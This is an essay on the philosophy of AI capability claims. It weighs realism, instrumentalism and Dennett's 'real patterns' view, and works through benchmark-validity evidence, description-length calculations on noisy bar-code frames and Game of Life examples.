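# Are AI capabilities real patterns? A position between realism and instrumentalism

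## What is in dispute when people say a model has a skill

People who build and test artificial intelligence usually describe a model by its skills. When a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, passes most of the tasks on a coding benchmark, its testers conclude that it is good at coding. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Nearly every new model is released with claims about its skills. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for instance, presents Fable 5.2 as setting a new standard in coding.

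The claim that a model has a skill could be about something in the model that produces its results, or it could only summarize those results. Psychologists have long argued over the same point in connection with intelligence tests, and philosophers of science know it as the dispute between realism and instrumentalism. The discussion is newer for AI. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) observed that nobody had properly examined what people mean when they say a model can do something.

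### Scores, forecasts and inner causes

People can mean different things when they call a model "good at coding". They may mean only that it passed most of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source software. For each problem, the model receives a project's code from before an issue was fixed and a description of the issue, and it writes a patch, which is a proposed change to the code. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, testers then apply the patch and run two sets of tests, one that the old code passed and one that it failed.

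A report of that sort stays true even when the benchmark is bad. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark with 731 public problems, on which the pass rate of the leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited the problems and estimated that about 30% were broken. Some had tests so strict that they rejected correct code, and others had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. It is still true that the best model passed 80.3% of the problems. But if only about 70% of the problems are sound, some of those passes must come from problems that OpenAI counts as broken, and it is no longer clear what can be inferred about the model from the figure.

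More often, people who call a model good at coding are predicting that it will probably produce a usable repair for a new fault in a new project. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tests whether a score of 60% means that a model can resolve 60% of real issues. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They also reviewed a sample of human-written patches that the projects had adopted, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this inconsistency, the paper estimates that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the automatic tests.

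The forecast was therefore too optimistic, but the models may still have had the skill. Each had one attempt, without the reviewer comments a human programmer would normally get, and better instructions might have removed many of the faults. The problem persists in newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

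People also make a stronger claim when they say that a model passed its tests *because* it is good at coding. This treats the skill as a cause, something inside the model that was there before the test began. The psychologist B. F. Skinner distrusted this step. The chapter *Latent variables* (Borsboom, 2009) opens with his 1987 warning that trouble starts once people make the noun "ability" out of the adjective "able".

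A benchmark score is a model's result on one benchmark, usually the percentage of tasks it passes. A capability is what a model can reliably do across a range of tasks. A construct is a quantity, such as reasoning ability, that testers infer from results and cannot observe directly. An evaluator who says one model has more coding ability than another is treating that capability as a construct.

Some researchers use "capability" more narrowly. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines it as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. Anyone can observe a capability in this sense, but it applies only to that protocol. Strictly speaking, changing the instructions or the number of attempts would give testers a new capability to measure. The broader sense is closer to what users want to know, but it leaves the boundaries between capabilities unclear.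 *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) divides the capabilities of language models into 14 domains, including reasoning and planning, and acknowledges that they overlap because a complex performance often draws on several at once. Repairing a program, for example, takes both reasoning and planning, so coding may not be a single capability.

### The case for an inner cause

The clearest statement of realism comes from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, held that a test is valid for measuring an attribute provided that the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the results. A thermometer meets both conditions, since temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. Capability realism applies this standard to AI, holding that a capability exists in the model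 independently of our tests and helps to cause the model's scores. If coding ability is real in this sense, having more of it causes a model to pass more coding tasks.

Realism is attractive mainly because it explains why scores on different tests agree. Suppose that half of all models are strong coders, which pass any given task with probability 0.9, and half are weak coders, which pass with probability 0.3. The overall pass rate on each task is then 60%. If results on two tasks were independent, a randomly chosen model would pass both with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The actual probability is the average of 0.9 × 0.9 and 0.3 × 0.3, which is 0.45. Results on the two tasks therefore agree more often than they would by chance, but this excess disappears among the strong models alone or the weak models alone. Psychometricians call this local independence, meaning that the observed results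 are statistically independent once the underlying variable is held fixed. A hidden common cause would produce both the excess agreement and its disappearance within each group.

Testers also tend to reason as realists, whatever they profess. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden note in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that even when John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test, a psychologist will grant that Jane may be more intelligent. One can only be mistaken about this if there is a fact about which of them is more intelligent. AI evaluators talk about error in the same way. OpenAI justified its audit on the ground that flawed evaluations can give a false understanding of capabilities, which would be impossible if a capability were nothing more than a score.

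The cause is hard to find. Interpretability researchers study which computations inside a model produce which outputs, and they have succeeded mainly with narrow behaviours. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, cites work on mechanisms for a place (Paris), an object (the Golden Gate Bridge) and an operation (addition), and judges that the field has yet to show a robust link between internal structures and anything as broad as reasoning. Statistical work has not identified the cause either. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) refers in places to capabilities "causing" benchmark scores, but acknowledges that its model is purely observational. To support the causal wording, researchers would have to intervene, for example by altering circuits that seem to be associated with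 a capability and measuring any change in the scores.

A good statistical fit can't replace that experiment either. Borsboom and colleagues recall a demonstration in which a researcher treated people's coin tosses as answers to test questions. The researcher used the Rasch model, a standard model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the person's ability and the question's difficulty. The tosses fit the model perfectly, although nobody supposes that the people differed in an ability to toss heads.

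A realist might reply that the cause does not have to operate inside each individual. The 2003 paper defends a version of this reply for human beings. It argues that differences in intelligence between people may cause differences in their scores, but that this does not show whether intelligence acts as a cause within any one person. The evidence for "If Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower" only compares Einstein with other people, even though the sentence seems to describe his mind. Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable (an unobserved quantity such as intelligence) must act within the individual if it is a cause at all. Borsboom, in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credited the objection with making clear how strong the assumptions behind such models are.

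This weaker realism does not support what people usually want to say about a new AI model. A comparison of a hundred models might show that differences in coding ability cause differences in scores, but it would not justify saying that one particular model passed its tasks because of its coding ability. Realism therefore does seem to need a cause inside the model, and nobody has isolated one for broad skills.

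### The case for a useful summary

Instrumentalism is the view that capability terms are tools for summarising and predicting scores and need not refer to anything. Borsboom and colleagues contrast the usual psychological traits with socio-economic status, which researchers calculate from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise increases a person's status but is not caused by it. The figure is useful if it helps to predict something else, such as health, and no one needs to look for it inside the person. An instrumentalist can think of coding ability in the same way, as a figure that testers calculate from results, with no need to search for it inside the model.

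This view is attractive because it requires no claims about hidden entities. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, take a similar view of whether language models understand anything. They argue that people attribute mental states to each other because doing so lets them predict behaviour while ignoring very complicated mechanics. The sensible question for a language model, then, is when the same attribution would be worth making. Freiesleben likewise holds that capability language has practical value because it helps people describe, predict and evaluate what models do.

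Instrumentalism is easy to confuse with operationalism, the stricter doctrine that a construct is just the procedure for measuring it. Peterson, in *Methodological empiricism*, explains the predominance of realism in psychological measurement as a reaction against operationalist thinking. That reaction is understandable, because if the procedure defines the construct, every test has its own construct. On this view, deleting the broken problems from SWE-Bench Pro would by definition change the ability it measures, and it would make no sense to ask whether the repaired benchmark measures coding ability better than the old one. An instrumentalist can keep using one term for both versions as long as it predicts well, and can fairly answer the argument from error by taking a misleading score to be one that leads to bad forecasts.

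Instrumentalists have more trouble explaining why some summaries keep predicting while others fail. Imagine two models that each pass 80% of the problems on a public coding benchmark. One reproduces repaired code from its training data, and the other can work out repairs for projects it has never seen. Freiesleben notes that language models train on so much text that a test may measure memorised answers. "Passes 80% of coding problems" describes both models equally well today, but on fresh problems it will hold only for the second. An instrumentalist can record afterwards which summary worked. To explain the difference beforehand, however, the instrumentalist has to mention something about the models themselves, and the summary then starts to look like more than a tool. Borsboom and colleagues repeat an old complaint from the philosophy of science that instrumentalism doesn't explain why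 people's predictive tools work.

One can reject the demand and say that science requires only a record of past success. This is a respectable philosophical answer, but it is less help to an evaluator, who has to decide before a model is deployed whether a high score will carry over to real use.

### A third position

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called a regularity in data a real pattern if it allows a description shorter than listing every data point. On the third position, a capability is real if attributing it to the model lets us describe the model's behaviour more briefly and predict it better than the alternatives do. A capability can be real in this sense even if no separate part of the model corresponds to it.

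*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) defends a view of this type about grammar, on which linguistic theory remains real even if no hard-coded circuit in a brain or neural network matches it. Like realism, the position allows a claim that a model has a capability to be false, since the description may fail to compress the data or may break down on new cases. But it does not require an isolated inner cause. It is less clear whether the position can explain why good summaries keep working, because "real pattern" may be only a new name for a summary that has worked so far.

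Anyone who defends the position for a particular capability must first say which data contain the pattern. Pass marks on a benchmark are one body of data and the patches themselves are another, and a regularity in the marks may be missing from the patches, as the maintainers' verdicts suggest. The defender must also show that attributing the skill to the model describes the data better than the alternatives do. A bare list of results is a weak alternative. Stronger ones are that the model has memorised these projects, or that it has a set of narrower skills instead of a single broad one. The lack of an inner part corresponding to the skill also needs explaining, since it may be harmless or may be a sign that the pattern will not last. The answers ought to change how people test, because a score on old tasks cannot by itself show that a pattern extends to new ones, and evaluators would have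 to know what further evidence to collect.

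## Dennett's test for a real pattern, worked on a noisy bar code

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asked whether beliefs exist. Most philosophers allowed only two answers, yes or no. Dennett thought beliefs were more like centres of gravity, which nobody can touch but which physicists have good reason to use. Other well-defined points are useless, such as his "lost sock center", the middle of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. To explain the difference between a good abstraction and a useless one, he turned to patterns, starting with pictures made of dots.

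### Six frames and the cost of sending them

Each picture, or frame, has ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along every row, making five black squares with white gaps between them. Dennett calls this pattern bar code. The program also added noise, meaning dots printed in the wrong colour. The noise affected 25% of the dots in frame A, 10% in B, 25% in C, 1% in D, 33% in E and 50% in F. The bars are obvious in D and still visible in E, but F looks like pure static.

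Suppose one person has to transmit a frame to another. The sender can always use the bit map, which lists the colour of each dot in turn. That takes 900 bits, and it works for any picture, however disorderly. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had defined a series as random if nothing much shorter than the full listing will reproduce it. Dennett therefore counts a pattern in some data as real if some description of the data takes fewer bits than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

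For frame D, the shorter description gives the rule for the bars and then lists the dots that break it. The combined cost is the description length. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, writes it as

L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model M, here the rule for the bars. L(D | M) is the number needed to recover the data D once the receiver has the model, here the list of wrong dots. A more complicated model is worth having only if it shortens the list by more than it adds to the rule.

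The length of the list depends on how the sender writes it. Ten bits can address any one dot, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. The nine wrong dots in frame D then take 90 bits, a tenth of the bit map. But the 90 wrong dots in frame B take 900 bits, which leaves no saving, and the 225 in frame A take 2,250. By this method only D would contain bar code, although the bars are plain to see in the others.

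A better code does without addresses. The sender states how many dots are wrong, and then picks out the right set from a numbered list of all sets of that size, which the receiver can generate without help. If a fraction e of the dots is wrong, this costs about 900 × H(e) bits, where

H(e) = −e log<sub>2</sub> e − (1 − e) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − e).

H(e) is the entropy, the average number of bits per dot needed to specify which dots are wrong. At 25% noise it is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415, or 0.811, so specifying the errors in all 900 dots takes about 730 bits.

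| Frame | Noise | Wrong dots | Bits, listing addresses | Bits, better code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| D | 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 2,970 | 823 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

The rule for the bars and the count of wrong dots add a few more bits to each total. Frame E therefore passes the test with less than 77 bits to spare, a margin small enough for the choice of language to matter. Suñé and Martínez (2019), in *Real patterns and indispensability*, note that changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest description only by a constant that does not depend on the data. That constant hardly matters in a dataset of millions of items. But frame E has only 900 dots, and it would fail the test in a language that needed 80 bits to encode "five bars".

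For frame F, the list of wrong dots is as long as the bit map, and the rule for the bars makes the description longer still. At 50% noise each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, so knowing the bars doesn't help a receiver predict any particular dot. No other noise rate is as bad. At 75% the frame would be a photographic negative of bar code with 25% noise, and as easy to describe as a frame with 25% noise. The number of wrong dots varies by chance, but about two times in three it will be within 15 of 450, and even 435 wrong dots would shorten the list by less than one bit. The same program printed all six frames, but Dennett refuses to say that F contains an "indiscernible pattern", because he thinks a pattern has to be something that an observer could in principle recognise.

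Dennett notes in a footnote that a computer's "random" numbers come from a short subroutine, so they are not really random. Someone who had the program and its starting number could regenerate every dot of F, quite possibly from far fewer than 900 bits. By the letter of the criterion, F would then contain a real pattern, though not bar code, and not one useful to a person who had only the dots. Such patterns are also hard to rule out. The length of the shortest program that outputs some data is its Kolmogorov complexity, and as Gładziejewski points out, no procedure can compute it for every string. Although people can prove that a pattern exists by producing a short description, they have no general way to prove that there is none.

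Comparing description lengths only ranks the descriptions someone has thought of, so it is easy to miss a better one, as Gładziejewski's own example shows. It compares three ways of describing the 16 digits 0110111001101110, with each error adding one bit. Repeating "01" eight times takes 2 bits to state and gets 10 digits wrong, for a total of 12 bits. Repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 bits and gets 2 digits wrong, for a total of 10. Copying out the string takes 16. The second description is the shortest of the three, but the string is exactly "01101110" written twice, which takes 8 bits and has no errors.

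### Names, formats and bets

The name "frame F" is much shorter than the 900-bit bit map, but it only works for a receiver who has a copy of the frame. Dennett argues that a system of description has to cope with any frame that might come up. There are 2<sup>900</sup> possible frames, so a system that gives each its own name needs names as long as the bit map. If sender and receiver agreed in advance to use only these six frames, three bits would be enough to pick one out, but the receiver would first need a codebook containing all six bit maps, or 5,400 bits.

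The choice of format does not change which patterns are in the data. If someone divides the dots of frame B into groups of four and writes each group as a single character in hexadecimal (a notation with 16 digits), a reader will find it hard to tell the result from a random series. The bars are still in the data, but people see edges much more easily than they find patterns in hexadecimal. Training also affects what people notice. Expert chess players recall a position from a real game far better than the same pieces scattered at random, while novices find both equally hard. On Dennett's view, these differences in eyesight and training do not affect which patterns exist.

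People also differ in how much they care about the noise. Someone who wants an exact copy of frame A needs the full list of wrong dots. Someone else may want to know only that the frame is bar code with 25% noise, and for that purpose A and C are the same. A third person may ignore the noise.

Dennett combines these interests in a story about two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses the plain bar code pattern, as it appears in frame E, and expects to be wrong about a third of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a much more complicated rule that is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says that Jones's pattern is only an appearance. Jones points to the winnings and replies that betting on an illusion would have led to bankruptcy.

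For a frame of 900 dots, the formula gives about 258 bits for Brown's list of exceptions and 823 for Jones's. Brown's whole description is shorter if the complicated rule takes less than about 565 more bits to state than the bars. In one-dollar bets at even odds, Brown makes an average of 90 cents a bet and Jones makes 34. But Jones earns more overall if Brown's calculations are so slow that Jones can place three bets in the time Brown needs for one.

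Both patterns are real by Dennett's criterion if both descriptions are shorter than the bit map. Gładziejewski separates whether a description is shorter than the data, which doesn't depend on the observer, from which of several good descriptions to use, which depends on the observer's aims, tolerance for error and capacity for calculation. Engineers, for example, still use Newton's mechanics for most jobs although Einstein's is more accurate. The drawback of accepting several patterns is that Dennett can't name one true description of the data, and some philosophers wanted a criterion that would count fewer patterns as real.

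### A stricter definition

James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a definition of a real pattern in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*. As Suñé and Martínez quote it, a pattern is real if and only if "it is projectible" and it has a model that carries information about at least one pattern "in an encoding that has logical depth less than the bit-map encoding" of that pattern. In addition, no "physically possible device" may be able to project that same pattern from another real pattern of lower logical depth. A projectible pattern holds for new cases as well as for the data in which someone found it. Logical depth is the number of steps that the shortest program takes to produce its output. Ladyman's *Patterns All The Way Up* describes a real pattern more simply as something that indispensably "figures in projectible generalisations that predict and explain the behaviour of the world".

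Suñé and Martínez restate the definition in terms of program length. Let K(D) be the length of the shortest program that outputs the dataset D, and K(D | P) the length of the shortest program that does so when given the pattern P. The information that P carries about D is I(D : P) = K(D) − K(D | P). P is real if and only if some dataset D meets two conditions. First, knowing P must make D shorter to describe, so I(D : P) > 0. Second, no pattern simpler than P may reproduce all of D, so any Q with K(D | Q) = 0 must have K(Q) ≥ K(P). Jones's bars pass because Brown's rule is too long to count as a simpler rival, and Brown's rule passes because the bars do not reproduce the whole frame.

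Many spurious patterns also pass Dennett's test. Suñé and Martínez construct a dataset from three random strings, A1, A2 and A3, of 200 megabytes each. They join the strings end to end and repeat the result, which makes 1,200 megabytes. Random strings do not compress, so no description of the dataset can be shorter than about 600 megabytes. Knowing A1 shortens the description by 200 megabytes, and A1 counts as a real pattern, as it should, because it occurs twice. Attaching another 200 megabytes of unrelated random digits to A1 gives a longer string, Q. Knowing Q saves as much as knowing A1, and no simpler string reproduces the dataset, so Q also counts as real, although half of it has nothing to do with the data.

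They fix this by discarding a pattern Q whenever a simpler pattern P makes it superfluous, which is when K(D | P, Q) = K(D | P) and K(P) < K(Q). The longer string Q adds nothing once we have A1, so it fails. A1 survives, and so does the full 600-megabyte string that contains it. A broad pattern and a narrower one inside it can therefore both be real, which matters for whether coding is one skill or several.

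Suñé and Martínez admit that, even under the repaired definition, anyone can turn a random string into a real pattern by writing it down twice and calling the result a dataset. They reply that the definition is of interest only for bona fide data, which come from actual research, but they leave it to others to say what makes data bona fide. This omission is awkward for capabilities because people put benchmarks together by hand, and if they include the same kind of problem many times, the repetition will look like a pattern in the results.

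### McAllister's case that every pattern is real

In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, the philosopher James McAllister (2026) argues that no such repair can succeed, because all patterns in data have an equal claim to be real. The essay appeared in a volume devoted to Dennett's paper. As one of the editors explains in the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), Dennett had planned to write a short response to each chapter but died before doing so. Replies to McAllister therefore have to come from other philosophers.

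McAllister starts from the fact that any dataset can be described as any pattern of the same length plus whatever remains after subtracting it. Frame D is both a bar code plus nine wrong dots and a checkerboard plus about 450 wrong dots. Scientists use this freedom to study different patterns in the same data. In measurements of sea level, oceanographers find a globe flattened by the earth's rotation. They also find broad hills and valleys caused by uneven gravity, which makes the sea around Iceland some 150 metres higher than around Sri Lanka. Tides, currents and winds add smaller differences. An oceanographer studying one of these patterns treats the others as noise.

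Anyone who thinks that only some patterns are real needs a criterion for telling which. McAllister requires that this criterion assume nothing about what the world contains and not depend on researchers' preferences. On this view, projectibility fails as a criterion. If a pattern fits one dataset with 10% noise and the next with 40%, it is present in both, and the researcher need only correct the noise figure. Calling the pattern unreal would mean setting an arbitrary limit on noise.

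McAllister rejects short description as a criterion for real patterns because it depends on the noise, which is not part of the pattern. Suppose a cause produces a pattern in one experiment, and this pattern gives the shortest description of the results. If the same cause operates amid different disturbances, another pattern, which by assumption has no cause, may give the shortest description, and the criterion would then pick the wrong pattern.

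McAllister's positive argument is that the world produces the whole dataset and must therefore produce every component of it. Data that one researcher discards as noise may be evidence for another. For example, astronomers who photographed the spectra of stars ignored the lines left by atmospheric ozone, until Elizabeth Griffin used those lines to study how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century.

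Petersen's *Multiple Patterns, Multiple Explanations*, a reply to an earlier paper by McAllister, argues that a pattern counts only if the pattern and its noise together take fewer bits to describe than the data. In frame D, the bar code and its exceptions take around a tenth of the 900 bits. The checkerboard and its exceptions take more than 900, so the checkerboard fails the test. Any dataset can be described as a pattern plus noise, but very few can be compressed, because there are so few short descriptions. Whatever code people fix in advance, fewer than one in 500,000 of the possible 900-dot frames can be shortened by 20 bits or more. McAllister is therefore wrong to hold that all patterns share the property Dennett was looking for.

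Projectibility also needs no arbitrary limit, because we can ask whether a pattern improves predictions at all. Suppose someone adds the nine wrong dots of frame D to the pattern, so that it fits D perfectly. A fresh frame from the same program will again have about nine wrong dots, but mostly different ones. Plain bar code will make about nine errors on that frame and the amended pattern about eighteen, so listing the errors will take more than 120 bits instead of 73. This shows that the additions make predictions worse, without anyone having to choose a noise level. McAllister asks what projectibility could mean to someone who already had every observation that science will ever make. It would mean nothing to that person, although some descriptions of those observations would still be shorter than others. We need projectibility because we have only part of the data.

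McAllister's argument about changing the disturbances is harder to answer. Dennett's frames already contain a case of it, since the same program prints the bars in every frame and only the noise varies. The bars give a short description of D but not of F, and Dennett accepts that there is no bar code in F. As for the rival pattern that nothing produced, if the new disturbances combine to create a regularity, that regularity is really in the new data, though it may not last. This reply works, but it gives up something realists wanted, because it makes a real pattern a feature of particular data, and a perfectly good cause can fail to leave one. An evaluator who finds no pattern in messy results therefore can't infer that the model lacks whatever would have produced one in cleaner conditions.

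A total can have a cause without every way of dividing it having its own, so it does not follow that every component must have a cause. If twelve people enter a room through one door, we can split them into seven and five without needing a second door to explain the five.

McAllister is right, though, that one dataset can contain many patterns that are all worth studying, and Petersen has a way to accommodate them. Temperatures at one place on earth rise and fall with the time of day and with the season. A description that captures the daily cycle treats the yearly one as noise, and the reverse, so each can shorten the other's list of exceptions. Petersen calls such patterns partial explanations if they carry information about the best possible compression of the data, p*. How far two of them, p and q, compete is given by

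[I(p : p*) + I(q : p*) − I(pq : p*)] / min[I(p : p*), I(q : p*)],

where pq is the two taken together. If p carries 100 bits of information about p* and q carries 60, and together they carry 160, the result is 0 and the patterns complement each other perfectly. If together they carry only 100, the result is 1 and q is redundant. The drawback is that nobody can compute p* in general. Researchers can see that a pattern compresses their data, but they will seldom know that it belongs to the best compression.

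Ladyman suggests an easier check, which is whether the same thing appears in different kinds of data. The last doubters accepted atoms after very different experiments gave the same value for Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard quantity of a substance. McAllister has argued elsewhere that agreement between datasets does not single out the real patterns either, but it does make it less likely that a pattern is an accident of one dataset. The check also fits the earlier coding example, where maintainers' verdicts were a second source of evidence and did not fully agree with the automatic tests.

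### Descriptions that leave things out

Dennett extends his test from dots to the sciences by treating a simple description of a system as a compressed version of a detailed one. In Gładziejewski's example, the pressure of a gas compresses a vast amount of information about its molecules. In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), Millhouse grants that data are compressible if and only if they contain a pattern. But he argues that treating simple descriptions as compressed versions of detailed ones fits awkwardly with what data scientists do, and that this weakens the usual justification for real patterns.

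The frames help show why the step is doubtful. "Five bars" is very short, but nobody could reconstruct frame A from it. An exact description takes more than 730 bits, nearly all of them to list the wrong dots. Outside such examples, people hardly ever supply that list. No one reporting the pressure of a gas adds the position and speed of each molecule, and a programmer building a face-recognition system wants it to disregard the lighting. These descriptions are short partly because they leave things out, and a description can do that without capturing any pattern. For example, "It has 900 dots" is a short, true description of frame F.

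A defender of Dennett can keep the criterion sharp by counting the list every time, as Petersen does. But hardly anyone has written out such a list for a scientific model, so hardly anyone has shown that such a model compresses its data. Alternatively, the defender can say in advance which details matter and how much distortion is acceptable, then ask for the shortest description within those limits. Kontoyiannis's *Model Selection via Rate-Distortion Theory* explores this kind of extension to the minimum description length principle, the statistical rule of choosing the model that gives the shortest total description of the data. That rule normally requires the description to reproduce the data exactly. Dennett comes close to the same idea when he counts A and C as one pattern. This second reply suits scientific practice better, but someone has to decide what may be lost, and a critic can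 always question that decision. For instance, when a benchmark records only whether a patch passed its tests, someone has decided that nothing else about the patch matters.

Millhouse has also proposed a different criterion. According to the Santa Fe Institute, it counts a pattern as less real the more complicated an interpretation people need to find it. The cautionary example is a dead salmon that researchers put in a brain scanner, where they found a signal that correlated with taking another person's perspective. In a more extreme case, anyone could turn the static in frame F into five perfect bars with a key that says which dots to reverse, but the key is 900 bits long and the bars come entirely from it. Counting the key's length against the pattern rules out such tricks, much as counting the codebook ruled out names. However, this makes reality a matter of degree, and people have to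 agree on how to measure the complexity of an interpretation.

### One frame or a whole family of them

Cosma Shalizi raises a different difficulty in *Brainchildren*, a Bactra Review note on a collection of Dennett's essays. Each of Dennett's frames is a single signal, and an exact description has to get every dot right. But people often want to reproduce a statistical ensemble, which is all the signals a random process can generate. Randomness is then easy to describe, because a model of coin tossing only has to produce random tosses, without matching a particular sequence.

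Someone who has only the dots probably can't reproduce frame F in fewer than 900 bits. But "toss a fair coin for each dot" takes only a few bits, and it describes a family of frames that could include F. "Bar code with 25% noise" fully describes the family that A and C belong to, but specifying either frame takes another 730 bits. If a short description of the family were enough for a pattern, pure static would qualify as well as the bars do.

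One can restore the difference by asking how well the description of the ensemble predicts individual dots. A model that gives each dot a probability of being black also determines the average number of bits needed to record each dot. That average is one bit for the fair coin, no better than the bit map, and 0.811 bits for bar code with 25% noise. Powell, in *Patterns and Noise*, attributes to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, the remark that an effective compressor is also an effective gambler, and Jones would win nothing by betting with the coin model. But the reply assumes that new frames keep coming from the same process. If someone alters the printer, the old probabilities may no longer be a good basis for bets.

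Working with ensembles also narrows the choice between descriptions. Shalizi and James Crutchfield proved that, apart from some technical exceptions, there is only one simplest model among those that predict an ensemble as well as its signals allow. If two rivals both predicted that well, their disagreement would no longer be a matter of taste. But Jones was trying to make good money with little effort, not to predict as well as possible, so the proof does not make bar code unreal. Shalizi declines to say what the proof means for Dennett's position.

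Most claims about what an AI model can do are about classes of tasks. Someone who says that a model can repair most faults in open-source projects does not have a fixed list of faults in mind, and would not withdraw the claim because the model failed to repair a particular one.

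## How a pattern can be real without a matching inner part

The dots in a frame stay where the program printed them. People use beliefs to predict what someone will do next, so to apply his argument to beliefs, Dennett needed patterns that change over time. He found them in the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Horton Conway invented.

### A chess player made of cells

Life runs on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. Time advances in ticks, and a single rule determines each cell's next state. If exactly two of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on at the next tick, whatever its state now. Otherwise it will be off. If three cells in a horizontal row are on and no others nearby are, the middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. Each end cell has only one, so it goes off. The cells directly above and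 below the middle cell have three each, so they come on. The row has become a column, and at the next tick it will be a row again.

A glider is a shape with five cells on. After four ticks, the same shape reappears one step further along a diagonal. No cell has moved, because a cell is a position on the grid, but anyone watching sees a glider travel across the screen. Other shapes, called "eaters", can destroy a glider in four ticks and then return to their original form. Predicting with gliders and eaters is much quicker than working out every cell, but it is riskier, because stray debris can break either shape, while the rule for cells has no exceptions.

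Mathematicians have proved that parts like these are enough to build a universal Turing machine, a simple device that can carry out any computation given the right program. Streams of gliders can serve as the tape that holds its symbols. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing version would take up about 10<sup>13</sup> cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres wide, and someone far enough away to see the whole screen would see only a haze. A universal machine can run a chess program, so Dennett imagines one that plays chess against itself.

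A predictor can work out what the haze will do by applying the rule to every cell. This never fails, but it takes 10<sup>13</sup> bits just to write down the grid. If one chess move takes 300,000 ticks, the predictor has to apply the rule 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> times to predict the move.

Someone who knows that the haze is a computer can read the glider streams as symbols and follow the program, which takes less work than tracking individual cells. But their prediction will fail if debris drifts in and breaks the machine. Someone tracking every cell would have predicted the breakage.

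Treating the haze as a chess player is quicker still. Four bits can record what is on a square, so a whole board takes 256 bits. The predictor assumes that the player wants to win and looks for a good move. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. Debris or a program that plays badly can still spoil the prediction. Even when neither does, Dennett estimates that the intentional stance usually rules out only about 90% of the legal moves. In a position with 35 legal moves, that leaves three or four.

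Life is an unusually tidy example because its cells obey one simple rule and whoever built the chess player would know how its moves depend on the gliders. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* treats beliefs as a better analogy for grammar, because what underlies a belief is complicated and probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to it. For instance, people believe that the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never thought about it. The same caution applies to AI models, since nobody has a blueprint connecting a model's arithmetic to its skills.

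### Fodor's clean copy

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs needed more than a pattern in behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, he held that people think in an inner language, Mentalese. On this view, believing that whales are mammals means standing in the right relation to a Mentalese sentence with that meaning. Dennett imagines a "syntactoscope" that could read such sentences in the brain. For Fodor, beliefs are real only if such an instrument would show the pattern we see in behaviour, and show it more clearly. The brain would hold a clean copy of the pattern, and slips and errors of observation would blur what we see. The program that made the bar code frames likewise started with perfect bars and then added noise.

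Dennett made a second set of frames to show that bars can appear without a clean copy. This time the black dots were densest around five evenly spaced centres and thinned out gradually between them, which gave a blurred picture. A program then picked vertical windows three dots high, at random and many times over, and let the majority colour in each window win. If each dot in a column has an 80% chance of being black, the chance of a black majority is

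0.8<sup>3</sup> + 3 × 0.8<sup>2</sup> × 0.2 = 0.896.

If each dot has a 20% chance of being black, the chance that at least two of three dots are black is only 0.104. Columns that start mostly black therefore get blacker, columns that start mostly white get whiter, and edges form between them. The program contains no instruction about where to put an edge.

A careful observer could tell the two sets apart, because edges that are one column out of place are more common in the second. Dennett thinks it can still be rational to ignore the difference and describe both as bar code, which is fair as long as nobody changes the process. If someone makes black dots more common throughout, the bars from the original program will keep their edges, but those from the voting program will widen because more columns will start out mostly black. The bars in the present frames are just as real without a clean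 copy, but the lack of one can affect what happens to them under new conditions.

On Dennett's account, the order in people's beliefs could arise in a similar way. Evolution and learning favour systems that behave sensibly, and a system can conform to a sensible rule without containing a statement of it, as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics. Language then makes the order look sharper than it is, because describing a complicated state of mind means choosing one word or another.

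Dennett gave an older example in a 1977 review of Fodor. A programmer said of a rival's chess program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early", and opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board. But nothing in the program meant "get the queen out early". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor replied that his theory covers what a system reasons with, such as its representation of the board. The theory does not require the system to represent the rules it follows when reasoning, unless it consults them.

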